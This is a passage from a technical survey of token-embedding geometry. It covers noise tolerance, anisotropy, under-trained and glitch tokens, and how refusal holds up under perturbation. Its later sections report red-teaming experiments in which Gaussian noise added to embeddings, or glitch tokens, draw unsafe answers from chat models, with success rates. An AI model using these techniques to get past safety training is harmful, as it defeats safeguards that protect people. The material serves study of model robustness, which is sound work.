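The original token still ranked first in half of the trials when the noise was 14.2 times as long as the embedding. At that length, the noisy vector has a cosine of only 0.07 with the original embedding. In a second sample of the same size, the original token lost first place in 1% of trials when the noise was 9.1 times as long as the embedding, and in 10% when it was 10.9 times as long.

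The formula Jia and colleagues derived for tokens at exact right angles predicts almost the same halfway point. It is √d / m, where d is the number of dimensions and m is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are rivals. Here m is 4.44, so the prediction is 64 / 4.44, or 14.4. The close neighbours lower the true figure by less than 2% because there are so few of them. At the halfway point, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.34 overtakes the original token in about 0.5% of trials, while each of the 130,000 tokens at right angles does so in only about 0.07%.

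This test ranked tokens by cosine, and the result also applies to Euclidean regions if the embeddings have equal lengths. Unequal lengths would raise the figure, if anything. For rivals at right angles to the original, the exit condition implies that crossing to a rival half or twice the original's length takes about a quarter more noise than crossing to one of the same length. Jia and colleagues found that Euclidean decoding lost the original token sooner, but in that comparison they shrank the embedding as they added noise. Shrinking can change the nearest token by itself, and it doesn't happen when someone adds a displacement to a full-length embedding.

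Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B also have 4,096 dimensions, vocabularies of similar size and equally small average cosines, so their halfway points should be near 14. A directed step about 1/25 as long takes a typical token across its nearest border.

### Evidence from text privacy

Text privacy researchers have run similar experiments for years. To share a text without revealing its exact words, they add noise to each word's embedding and release the word whose embedding is nearest to the result. How often that is the original word directly measures how much noise can be added before the embedding leaves the word's region.

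Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *dχ-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied the most common version of this method. The noise has a uniformly random direction and an average length of n/ε, where n is the number of dimensions and ε is a privacy parameter. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. They added this noise to the vectors of 5,000 random words from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, three older sets of word embeddings with up to 300 dimensions and between 400,000 and 3 million words. For each noisy vector, they recorded whether the nearest word was the original, one of its 100 nearest neighbours or a more distant word.

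One would expect moderate noise to replace a word with a similar one, but the result was almost always either the original or an unrelated word. In their example sentence about a patient diagnosed with depression, the words "was diagnosed with" survived while "depression" became "evanston". (There were exceptions: "Oak", in a street name, became "poplar".)

This happens because noise strong enough to leave the region is also strong enough to scramble the order of the neighbours outside it. In the 300-dimensional GloVe table, the average inner radius is 2.90, so the noise must have a component of about that size toward the nearest neighbour before that neighbour becomes closer than the original. But a component of only 0.28 in the right direction can make the second-nearest neighbour closer than the nearest, and 1.00 is enough for the 101st. The inner radius averages 1.49 in fastText and 0.76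 in Word2Vec, again several times the gap between successive neighbours.

In these tables, too, random noise can be much longer than the inner radius. For GloVe, the mixture of original and unrelated words appeared as ε rose from 10 to 20 and the average noise length fell from 30 to 15, which is ten to five times the average inner radius. For Word2Vec, the range is about seven to eight times.

In *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT*, Qu, Kong and colleagues (2021) added noise to the token embeddings of film reviews and counted how many tokens they could recover by looking for the nearest embedding. They used the embeddings of BERT, an early Google language model with 768 dimensions.

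| Average length of noise | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| 4.4 | 95% |
| 5.1 | 85% |
| 6.1 | 64% |
| 7.7 | 34% |
| 10.2 | 11% |
| 15.4 | 2% |

The average distance between BERT's token embeddings is less than 2. Even the shortest noise in the table moved a token more than twice that far, and 19 in 20 tokens still decoded correctly. In 768 dimensions, noise of length 4.4 has a typical component of about 0.16 in any one direction. Results on Quora question pairs were almost identical.

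The decline is gradual because it averages over many tokens and noise draws. At length 7.7, the token "emotions" came back in 14% of 1,000 draws, and the other draws produced more than 800 different words. Related words such as "emotion" and "hormones" were among the most frequent replacements, but each can account for only a small share of the draws.

The region's size also depends on how a model learns its embedding table. In pilot experiments, Qu and colleagues trained BERT's embeddings while adding noise to them. The embeddings became harder to confuse with one another at the same noise level, which weakened privacy, so the researchers froze the table from then on. The spacing in today's tables therefore comes from ordinary training on exact embeddings, and training with noise can widen it.

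Other privacy studies are harder to use as measurements of region size. Mai, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Split-and-Denoise*, added the same kind of noise to the embeddings of BERT, GPT-2 and T5, then shortened any noisy vector that was longer than the longest embedding. Shortening can move a vector across a Euclidean border, so the results don't show the effect of the noise alone. Harel, Gilboa and Pinter (2025), in *Token-Level Privacy in Large Language Models*, object that the method of Qu and colleagues needs a high privacy parameter, meaning little noise, which may let even a simple attacker reconstruct the tokens. This weakness is what one would expect if token regions are large in most directions.

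### GPT-J and the effect of a shared mean

Anisotropy is the tendency of embeddings to cluster in a few directions instead of spreading evenly. In an extreme form, all token embeddings share a large mean vector. GPT-J, an open model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, is a clear example.

*Mapping the semantic void*, a study of GPT-J's input table, found that the embeddings have lengths close to 2, all between 1.74 and 2.24. Their average, the centroid, is 1.718 from the origin but only 0.9 to 1.1 from about 97% of tokens. Of the rest, about 500 are further from the centroid, up to 1.3 away, and about 1,000 are closer, some as close as 0.06.

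Readers of the study pointed out that normally distributed points in high dimension form a thin shell around any reference point, not only around their centre, so the shell is less remarkable than it looks. It also doesn't show how close a token's nearest neighbour is. The large centroid is more informative because it is not a by-product of high dimension.

The average dot product of two GPT-J embeddings equals the squared length of the centroid, 2.95. Dividing by the squared length of an embedding, about 4, gives an average cosine of about 0.74, compared with 0.016 in Llama-3.1-8B. The average squared distance between two tokens is twice their average squared distance from the centroid, so two GPT-J tokens are typically about 1.4 apart. Embeddings of length 2 at right angles would be 2.8 apart.

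Suppose someone adds the same vector μ to every embedding in a table:

- Euclidean regions keep their shape and size. The exit condition depends only on the differences e_j − e_i, which do not change, so each region simply moves by μ along with its token.
- Dot-product regions stay where they are. For any point x, the extra term x·μ is the same for all tokens and does not affect which one wins. But the embeddings themselves have moved, so some may now lie in another token's region.
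- Cosine regions change shape. As μ grows, all embeddings point in more nearly the same direction, and the angles that separate them shrink.

A shared mean therefore doesn't change how long a displacement must be to leave a Euclidean region, but it reduces that length relative to the embedding's, because every embedding is now longer. Jia and colleagues calculate this reduction for the case where all token embeddings share a component at right angles to the rest. If that component makes up a share ρ of each embedding's squared length, the relative length at which noise changes the token is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). This factor is about 0.5 for GPT-J, where ρ is about 0.74, and 0.99 for Llama-3.1-8B.

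Comparing models by relative length can be misleading. About three quarters of a GPT-J embedding's squared length is common to all tokens. A displacement of relative length 1 has a length of 2 in GPT-J, twice the length of the embedding's token-specific part. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly the whole embedding is token-specific.

Embeddings can be crowded in other ways even when their mean cosine is small. If half of them pointed one way and half the opposite way, the mean cosine would be about zero, though all of them lay on a single line. The mean squared cosine detects this, because it equals 1/k when directions are spread evenly over k dimensions. The means and standard deviations that Jia and colleagues report give a k of about 1,600 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1,300 for Qwen3-8B, 700 for Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B and 400 for LLaDA-8B. All four tables have 4,096 dimensions, so their embeddings are far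 from evenly spread, but they are nowhere near confined to a few directions. The noise test suggests that this unevenness matters little for random displacements, since the Nemotron table behaved almost exactly like one with all tokens at right angles.

### Where anisotropy comes from

A common explanation begins with the output table. If h is the model's final vector and p_j the probability it gives token j, one step of gradient descent changes that token's output vector w_j by

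−η (p_j − y_j) h,

where η is the step size, and y_j is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others. The step pulls the correct token's vector toward h and pushes every other vector away from it. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so it receives mostly pushes. If the final vectors have a direction in common, the rare tokens all drift the opposite way together.

This can't fully explain a shared mean. The probabilities p_j add up to 1, and so do the y_j, so the changes to all the output vectors cancel out and their average doesn't move. But most developers use the optimiser Adam or a variant of it, which divides each step by a running estimate of how large the recent gradients for that parameter have been. Rare tokens have small gradients, so the division enlarges the pushes on them relative to the pulls on frequent tokens. The changes then no longer cancel, and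 the average of the table can move.

Both effects act on the output table, and they reach the input vectors only if the model uses the same table for input and output. With separate tables, the loss changes an input row only when its token occurs in the text. This fits the small average cosines of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have separate tables. But GPT-J also has separate tables, and its input embeddings share a large mean, which needs another explanation.

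Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers. The measurements of input tables are evidence against this, at least for anisotropy in the form of a large shared mean, because Llama and Qwen models are standard transformers and their token embeddings have almost no shared mean. Hidden states, the vectors that one block passes to the next, can be very different. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) examined models from the Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Phi-3 and Qwen2 series and found that some hidden states in every model were far longer than the rest, especially at the first position of the text. Within a model, these long vectors pointed in very similar directions across all layers and tokens.

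A model's input embeddings can therefore be nearly at right angles to each other even when its hidden states point in similar directions a few layers later. We can't use the average cosine between hidden states to estimate the distances between rows of the input table, and only those distances determine the token regions.

### Do embeddings lie on a smooth surface?

Some theories of language models assume that embeddings lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with the same number of dimensions everywhere. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this assumption on the input embedding tables of GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

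The test counts how many other embeddings lie within a given distance of a token and tracks how the count grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the distance quadruples the count, and on a smooth k-dimensional surface it multiplies the count by 2^k. A plot of count against distance on logarithmic scales is then a straight line with slope k. A sudden change in slope is evidence against a smooth surface near that token. A weaker version of the smooth-surface hypothesis allows the slope to fall with distance but not to rise.

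The test rejected a smooth surface for 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma-7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral-7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia-6.9B. This is about one token in a thousand, although the paper describes rejections as frequent. A significance threshold of 0.001 would produce about as many rejections by chance if it was not already corrected for the number of tests. The smallest p-values, between 5 × 10^−9 and 3 × 10^−7, are too low to be plausibly explained by chance, so at least a few of the irregularities appear to be real. The test's failure to reject smoothness for the other tokens is not evidence that the surface is smooth there.

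The estimated dimensions vary more. In Mistral-7B, the median is 48 at short distances and 6 at longer ones. Llemma-7B has the same set of tokens, but its medians are 4,096 and 11. Embeddings can therefore be arranged very differently in two models with the same vocabulary, which is another reason to measure each table separately.

Robinson and colleagues expect prompts that contain irregular tokens to produce less stable replies. They base this on a mathematical argument about typical transformers and leave experiments on actual replies to future work. The test is of limited use for studying token regions, because a Euclidean region has flat faces and no dents however the embeddings are arranged, and a rejection doesn't establish that the region is small or that the model behaves differently inside it.

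### Regions on the output side

Some studies also divide a space into one region per token, but at the model's output. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* assigns each hidden state to the token that would score highest as the next word. It examines six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and estimates that their hidden states occupy 1% to 3% of the available dimensions. It also measures the share of these states that lie close to a border between two regions.

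When a hidden state is near such a border, the model gives two next words almost equal probability. For example, after "The dog eats the", the final vector might lie between the regions of " food" and " apples". Its distance from the border does not measure how far someone could move the embedding of " dog" in the prompt before another token became the nearest. The model computes the final vector from all the tokens so far, and a small change to one input may move it a long way or hardly at all.

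The borders also differ. Output borders depend on dot products with the output table, which in an untied model is almost unrelated to the input table. Even in a tied model, where both sides use the same vectors, the embeddings and the final hidden states lie in different parts of the space. The share of hidden states near an output border is therefore not an estimate of the share of displaced embeddings near an input border.

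## Rare and under-trained tokens

The measurements above describe typical tokens. The most likely exceptions are tokens that hardly ever appear in training text, because the model has barely learned their embeddings. Safety training is also less likely to cover these tokens.

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Cooper and Watkins, 2023) described a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave erratically. Many of them made GPT-3 give varying answers at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable next token. Researchers now call tokens with such effects glitch tokens. A common cause is that developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. A username that is common in the tokenizer's data gets its own token, but if the name is almost absent from the model's training data, the model learns next to nothing about that token.

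### How frequency shapes an embedding

In a model with separate input and output tables, the gradient for row i of the input table is a sum over the positions where token i occurs:

∂L/∂e_i = Σ ∂L/∂v_t, over all positions t with x_t = i.

Here L is the prediction loss, x_t is the token at position t, and v_t is the vector at that position. If the token does not occur in a training step, the sum is empty, so the gradient is zero.

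An untouched row's final value depends on its random starting value and on weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, a row e_i without a gradient becomes (1 − ηλ)e_i at each step. If η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, about 5% of its length remains after 100,000 steps and about 0.01% after 300,000. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that developers apply weight decay differently. OLMo v1.7 decays the whole table, so its untrained rows are close to zero. GPT-NeoX and Pythia decay only the rows in use at each step, and the first version of OLMo did not use weight decay, so untouched rows in these models do not shrink to zero.

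*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) points out that the optimiser Adam makes a relatively large change to a rare token's row when the token does occur. Adam divides each update by a running average of gradient size, and for a rare token that average comes almost entirely from the new gradient, so the gradient's size largely cancels out. With common settings (0.9 and 0.95 for Adam's two averaging constants), a single isolated occurrence moves each coordinate by about six learning rates in total. In 4,096 dimensions, at a learning rate of 0.0003, the row moves by about 0.11. If its coordinates started with a standard deviation of 0.02, its initial length was about 1.28, so a handful of occurrences can't take it far from its random start.

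Even the input embeddings of ordinary tokens change slowly at first. Lopardo and colleagues found that after 20,000 training steps of the untied OLMo-1B, the average cosine similarity between an embedding and its starting value was 0.87 in the input table and 0.56 in the output table. This slow change may partly explain why input embeddings are nearly orthogonal to each other, since random starting vectors are too.

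In a tied table, the output side also changes every row at every step. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, split the output gradient for a rare token into three parts:

- a pull towards contexts in which this token comes next
- a push away from contexts in which a common token comes next
- a push away from contexts in which another rare token comes next

Researchers trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and classed the least frequent 20% of its vocabulary as rare. The rare tokens' vectors drifted away from the rest early in training, and the other vectors then began to crowd together as well. When the researchers froze the rare vectors at their starting values, the evenness of the whole embedding table's spread, measured from 0 to 1, rose from 0.29 to 0.74. The model predicted common tokens slightly better but rare ones much worse. Its perplexity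 on rare tokens, roughly the number of equally likely options it was choosing between, rose from 814 to 3,018.

The push from common tokens' contexts caused most of the damage. Removing only the push from other rare tokens' contexts still left evenness at just 0.32, and perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times higher than when the push from common tokens' contexts was removed. The model was small, but the result suggests a mechanism for the finding in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019) that most embeddings in tied tables ended up in a narrow cone.

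When a model uses the same embedding table for input and output, a token that never occurs in training receives only the updates that lower its predicted probability. These updates are nearly the same for every unused token, so the embeddings of unused tokens end up pointing in similar directions.

### Finding under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo used these patterns to search for under-trained tokens. For models with separate tables, they ranked tokens by the length of the input embedding, shortest first. For tied models, they averaged the vectors of known unused tokens, such as reserved placeholders, and ranked the others by cosine distance from this average. *MUTANT* (2025) created such a reference by adding dummy vocabulary tokens that never occurred in the training data.

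Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that lead a model to repeat a token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. To check the shortlist, they ran the same test on nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo v1.7. They confirmed 191 of 49,575 tokens, 175 of which were in the top 2%.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tables | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
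|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | tied | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | separate | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | separate | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | separate | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | separate | 556 | 0.43% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | separate | 462 | 0.36% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | tied | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | tied | 3,161 | 1.2% |
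| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | separate | 2,450 | 1.6% |

The number of under-trained tokens seems to depend heavily on how well the tokenizer's training data matches the model's. GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the data used to build that tokenizer, and OLMo has almost 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. The method can't confirm more than 2% of a vocabulary, so the count for Qwen1.5, where 83% of the candidates were confirmed, is probably too low.

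Many under-trained tokens are leftovers from building the tokenizer, which merges short pieces into longer ones and keeps the intermediate pieces. The piece "rastructure", for example, hardly ever occurs on its own because the tokenizer almost always merges it into "Infrastructure". The mix depends on the model. According to *From Where Words Come* (2026), variable names and their parts make up 44% of the under-trained tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 3B, while most of those in CodeGemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 3B are non-Latin words or characters.

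Looser tests on newer models give much higher counts. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Between 12% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.5% (Mistral-7B) of tokens failed at least one task, and 7% to 10% failed repetition. In Llama-3.1-8B, 11,733 tokens failed repetition, about 21 times the number that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The newer test covers the whole vocabulary and requires an exact copy in a single reply. A failure can therefore come from a model's general weakness at copying or spelling, and most of these glitch tokens may not be under-trained. Llama-3.1-70B had fewer failures than the 8B model on the same vocabulary.

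### Tokens inside the convex hull

Rare tokens are also the most likely to lie inside the convex hull of an embedding table, where a token's region is bounded and the token can never have the highest dot product. *Stolen Probability* measured the effect in small language models with 50 to 200 dimensions. It recorded the highest probability the model gave each word on the training text, then averaged these values for the top 500 words inside the hull and the top 500 other words. In a 200-dimensional recurrent network, the average was 0.1% for words inside the hull and 99% for the others. In another 200-dimensional design, the averages were 40% and 97%.

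The experiment also found more than 2,000 interior words in every model, but this count is weak evidence of how common they are, because the researchers tuned their approximate detector until it classified at least 1,000 words as interior. The later, exact test by Grivas and colleagues found tokens that can never be selected in only 13 translation models and in no language model. All 13 came from one family with 512 dimensions, and nearly all the affected tokens were rare fragments or noise. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more language models and found no unselectable tokens.

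These results concern output tables, and input tables trained with weight decay may well differ. Decay pulls untouched rows towards the origin. If the table's average is near the origin, these rows end up deep inside the hull. For 128,000 normally distributed random embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, the hull contains every point whose distance from the average is less than about 2% of the typical embedding length. Under-trained tokens in models such as OLMo v1.7 therefore probably have bounded input regions, even if almost no output embedding is inside the hull.

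### What this does to token regions

An under-trained token can have a tiny or a large region, depending on how training affected its embedding row. The table below compares four cases using the formulas from earlier sections, assuming 4,096 dimensions and ordinary embeddings of length 1. The two middle rows of the table also assume 500 untouched tokens that all ended up in the same state.

| Token | Inner radius | Random noise that changes the token half the time |
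|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cosine of 0.32 with nearest neighbour | 0.58 | about 14 |
| Untouched, shrunk by weight decay to length 0.01 | 0.007 | about 0.2 |
| Untouched in a tied table, cosine of 0.99 with the other untouched tokens | 0.07 | about 2 |
| Untouched, still at a random starting value of length 1 | 0.71 | about 14 |

Shrunken rows are close together in absolute distance, but not relative to their length. Their inner radius is still 0.71 times their length, the same as for an isolated row. In the tied case, the untouched rows are close together both in absolute distance and relative to their length.

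When noise is added to a shrunken embedding row, the original row has little influence on what the model receives. If the first normalisation layer uses 10^−5 for the small constant ε, a common value, then ε dominates for a row of length 0.01, and the layer's output has only about 5% of its usual strength. Adding random noise of length 0.1 raises this to about 44%, and nearly all of the output then comes from the noise. The same noise would hardly affect an ordinary embedding. The noisy vector would still usually decode to the original token.

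Real embedding tables show signs of such clusters. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that glitch tokens tend to lie near each other, and built a detector that searches for these groups. The detector found an average of 63% of the glitch tokens across eight models, so many of the others may be isolated. In GPT-J, some tokens are only 0.06 from the centroid of the table. Any two of these tokens are at most 0.12 apart, so their inner radius is at most 0.06, whereas half the distance between two typical GPT-J tokens is about 0.7. These are plausibly the under-trained tokens, though this is not established.

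Weight decay might also explain why the distances between vocabulary vectors range down to zero in Llama and OLMo models but not in Pythia, where training does not shrink the unused rows. The minimum inner radii given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B cover only 99% of tokens and are fractions of the length of each token's vector, so a few hundred tokens could still sit in such clusters and have tiny regions.

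### What safety training adds

Safety training probably changes the embeddings of rare tokens very little. For example, a set of 256 requests with 20 tokens each contains at most 5,120 different tokens, or 4% of Llama 3's vocabulary, and real requests repeat many words. The model's replies also use the input embeddings during training, but refusals tend to reuse the same phrases. A large multilingual corpus covers many more tokens, but few of those that almost never appear in ordinary text.

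Many developers fine-tune with adapters such as LoRA, which train small added matrices and freeze the original parameters. If they attach these matrices only to the attention and feed-forward layers, as is common, the embedding table does not change. Full fine-tuning of a tied table changes every row through the output side, but it only pushes the rows of tokens absent from the fine-tuning data further in a shared direction.

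Whether a model refuses a request containing a rare token should therefore depend mainly on how its later layers respond to a vector they have seldom or never processed. This is an inference from how training works, not a measurement. A direct test would group tokens by their frequency in the training data and compare refusal rates on otherwise similar requests.

Experiments with glitch tokens provide indirect evidence. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues gave each of three models 1,000 harmful requests, each containing a randomly chosen glitch token. They then repeated the test with two repairs. One mixes the glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbours, while the other leaves the embedding table unchanged and spells the same text with different, normal tokens. Neither repair works for every token, and the tokens that weren't repaired stayed in the test.

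| Model | Unsafe answers, original | Embedding mixed with neighbours | Same text, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 6.2% | 4.1% |

Both repairs leave the wording of the request and the later layers unchanged, so the drop must come from the vectors that the network receives. Refusal in these models therefore depends on the input vectors as well as the text, and it is weaker when the network handles some of those vectors badly, even though they are exact rows of the embedding table.

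The experiment does not isolate the effect of token frequency, because the researchers selected tokens that caused failures in repetition, spelling or counting. They also did not test the same requests without a glitch token, so it is unclear how far the repaired rates remain above normal.

In an earlier study by much of the same team, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), editing embeddings had a far larger effect, reducing the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87%. Randomly chosen glitch tokens averaged only 23.4%, which suggests that the starting rate depends heavily on which tokens researchers choose and how they use them. The 96.36% figure should not be taken as the failure rate of a typical rare token.

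Even when a rare token is replaced with common pieces, the model may not have seen similar input in safety training. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Liu and Wu, 2026) found no deliberately fragmented words in three public alignment datasets. The low rates after respelling therefore also rely on generalisation, but to new sequences of well-trained vectors rather than to barely trained ones.

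## Random displacement: does refusal survive noise?

A noisy vector that still decodes to the original token may no longer work as the same word inside the model. That change alone doesn't determine whether the model still refuses, because a refusal depends on the whole request.

### How definitions fade in GPT-J

A follow-up to *Mapping the semantic void* tested how GPT-J defines displaced embeddings. It used ten single-token words, including " broccoli", " trumpet" and " London", and added 100 random displacements to each word's embedding at seven lengths from 0.1 to 4.6. It put every displaced vector into a prompt asking for a typical definition and counted how many of the 100 replies contained a key phrase from the original definition.

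The count fell as the displacements grew, following a similar curve for many words. Circular definitions, which use the word to define itself, became more common at first, then less common. Traces of the original definitions remained even at a displacement length of 4.6, although a GPT-J embedding is only about 2 long.

Nearly all of these vectors should still decode to the original word. In 4,096 dimensions, noise of length 4.6 typically moves a vector only 0.07 in any one direction, while the border with a typical GPT-J token is about 0.7 away. Only a token within about 0.33 of the original would become the nearest one in more than 1% of draws. The definitions therefore faded well inside the original word's token region.

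A second version of the experiment moved each displaced vector back to the token's original distance from the centroid, about 1. The definitions then faded much faster and were almost gone once a vector was more than 1 from its token. The last column of the table is this reference's own calculation, for noise at right angles to the token's offset from the centroid.

| Length of noise | Distance from token after rescaling | Remaining share of the token's own offset |
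|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 76% |
| 1.6 | 0.96 | 53% |
| 2.35 | 1.10 | 39% |
| 4.6 | 1.27 | 21% |

Part of the difference comes from how distance is measured. After rescaling, noise of length 4.6 ends up only 1.27 from the token, so a curve plotted against distance looks steeper. But the definitions also faded sooner for the same noise. Rescaling shrinks the noise and the token's own offset by the same factor but leaves the large mean vector shared by all GPT-J embeddings at full size, so the part that distinguishes the word becomes weak compared with the part all words share.

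GPT-J's replies at random points fit this explanation. At 1,000 points sampled about as far from the centroid as the tokens, 63% of the definitions were about belonging to a group, such as "a person who is a member of a group". Four vague themes covered 94% of the replies.

If all tokens were equally far from the centroid, rescaling would never change which token is nearest. Two vectors can therefore decode to the same word even when GPT-J gives the word's definition for one and a vague phrase for the other.

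### Noise and refusal in six models

GPT-J has no refusal training, so its results concern only meaning. Dubey and colleagues tested refusal in six open-weight chat models by adding independent Gaussian noise to every embedding of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Every model eventually gave an unsafe answer to every request.

| Model | Requests with an unsafe answer in 20 runs, no noise | Same, with noise | Average runs to first unsafe answer | Most runs needed |
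|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 1.8 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 93% | 9.0 | 160 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 100% | 1.7 | 14 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 100% | 1.4 | 8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% | 1.7 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 100% | 1.6 | 12 |

The last two models rarely refuse even without noise. The change is large for the first three, and repeated sampling can't explain it because the baseline also allowed 20 runs.

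Counting a request as a success if any of its 20 runs gives an unsafe answer hides how much the models differ. If each run on a request has a probability p of an unsafe answer, the first unsafe answer takes 1/p runs on average. p varies across requests, and the average of 1/p is never smaller than 1 divided by the average p. So 1 divided by the average number of runs is a rough lower limit on the share of single runs that were unsafe. It comes to 11% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 73% for GLM-4-9B.

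Random coverage at these lengths is then at most about 89%, 44% and 27%, and degenerate replies lower it further. The lengths are also unfavourable ones, because the researchers tried several on a small sample of requests and kept the one that produced the most unsafe answers from each model. With longer noise, the unsafe share fell and degenerate replies became more common, though the models still refused some of the time.

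The definition of "unsafe" was fairly broad and included answers that gave only part of the requested material, as well as looping text with harmful content. JailbreakBench also contains requests for personal medical, legal or financial advice, some of which are much less dangerous to answer than the other requests in the set.

### Does the noise stay inside the token regions?

Dubey and colleagues report the ratio of the noise's length to the embeddings' length, which ranges from about 6% to 240%. The 6% is from SmolLM3-3B, whose baseline is at least 60%, so it is not evidence that a tiny displacement breaks a working refusal. Among the four models with a baseline below 60%, the ratio ranges from 39% to 220%.

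The exit condition shows whether noise of this size changes the text. The figures below are this reference's own calculations. In the worst case among the six models, the noise is 2.4 times as long as the embedding and spread over 4,096 dimensions, so its typical component toward any one rival is 2.4/64, or 0.0375 embedding lengths. In Llama-3.1-8B's table, at least 99% of ordinary tokens have an inner radius of 0.37 or more, so crossing to a rival takes a component about ten times the typical size. The chance that any of 128,000 rivals becomes nearer is below 10^−17. In a table as crowded as Moonlight-16B-A3B's, where the corresponding radius is 0.30, the chance would still be below 10^−9.

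The ratio is less certain than this arithmetic suggests. Dubey and colleagues averaged embedding length over the model's whole context window, including the padding tokens that fill unused positions. A JailbreakBench request is only one or two sentences long, so padding dominates the average. If the padding embedding is shorter than those of ordinary words, the ratio overstates the noise on the words, and if it is longer, the ratio understates it. Padding may account for some of the spread between models.

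The error would have to be large to matter here. In measurements by Jia and colleagues on a table of the same dimension, 1% of noisy vectors no longer mapped to their original token when the noise was 9.1 times as long as the embedding. The true ratio would have to be almost four times the largest one reported to reach 9.1.

Dubey and colleagues also added noise to the chat template's special tokens, which mark where the user's turn begins and ends. Jia and colleagues did not measure special tokens, so the size of the regions around them is unknown. Special tokens aside, the noisy requests almost certainly still decode to the same text. Worst-case coverage therefore fails for these models on every request in the set, and the guaranteed radius is shorter than the added noise.

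### A second experiment, with stricter judging

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, ran a similar experiment on five models, with up to 400 harmful requests from AdvBench. Biroli added noise only to the words of the request, not to the chat template, and set the noise's length for each model so that a typical request would draw an unsafe answer in roughly 1% to 5% of runs. The rates therefore partly reflect that choice, but the comparisons between them are informative.

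Biroli applied the same noise to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has no refusal training, and to the instruction-tuned version, which has it. The base model answered a typical request unsafely about half the time. The fitted values for the tuned model imply a rate of about 1%. Instruction tuning used only text, yet most of its effect carried over to embeddings that text never produces.

How well refusal survives noise depends strongly on the length of the noise vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, the typical unsafe rate rose from 0 to 18% when the vector became about 30% longer. For Qwen2.5-3B, doubling the length raised the rate from 0.1% to 4.5%. Beyond that, the rate levelled off because the noise had begun to destroy the request itself.

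The two studies report different results for Llama-3.1-8B. Biroli's noise was within 10% of the length that Dubey and colleagues used, but Biroli's fitted rate for a typical request is about 6% per run, while Dubey and colleagues' average is at least 56%. The studies used different requests, judges and sampling settings, and Biroli cut replies off after 96 tokens. The intact template may also have helped the model to refuse. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations separately.

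The measured rate of unsafe replies depends on the judge. On the same replies from Qwen2.5-3B, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Biroli then read 500 replies without seeing the verdicts. Only 14% of the replies Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged. But 3 of the 96 replies that both judges had passed were also harmful, and nearly all replies fall into that group. If the same rate holds across the whole group, the true rate of harmful replies would be near 4%, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 9%. Granite's total may therefore be about right even though most of its flags are wrong.

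Biroli also scrambled the text of the requests by changing the case of letters, shuffling them within words and occasionally replacing them. Qwen2.5-3B's typical unsafe rate on these requests, as measured with Granite, was 1.2%, between the rates for shorter and longer embedding noise (0.5% and 4.4%). Scrambled text still reaches the model as exact rows of the embedding table, so at least part of the weakness applies to unusual input in general, not just to the space between rows.

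### What repetition adds

The share of requests that fail at least once in many runs depends on how failure rates vary between requests, as well as on the average rate. Suppose one request fails in 10% of runs and another in 0.1%. Over 100 runs, the first is almost certain to fail at least once and the second has a 9.5% chance, so the expected share is about 55%. If both requests had the average rate of about 5%, the expected share would be 99.4%. With many runs, the share depends almost entirely on the requests that fail least often.

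Biroli found such a spread in all five models. A formula in which the logarithm of a request's unsafe rate per run follows a bell curve was fitted to at most 100 noise draws per request. It predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 draws with an average error of about a quarter, for both Qwen chat models and under every way of labelling the replies.

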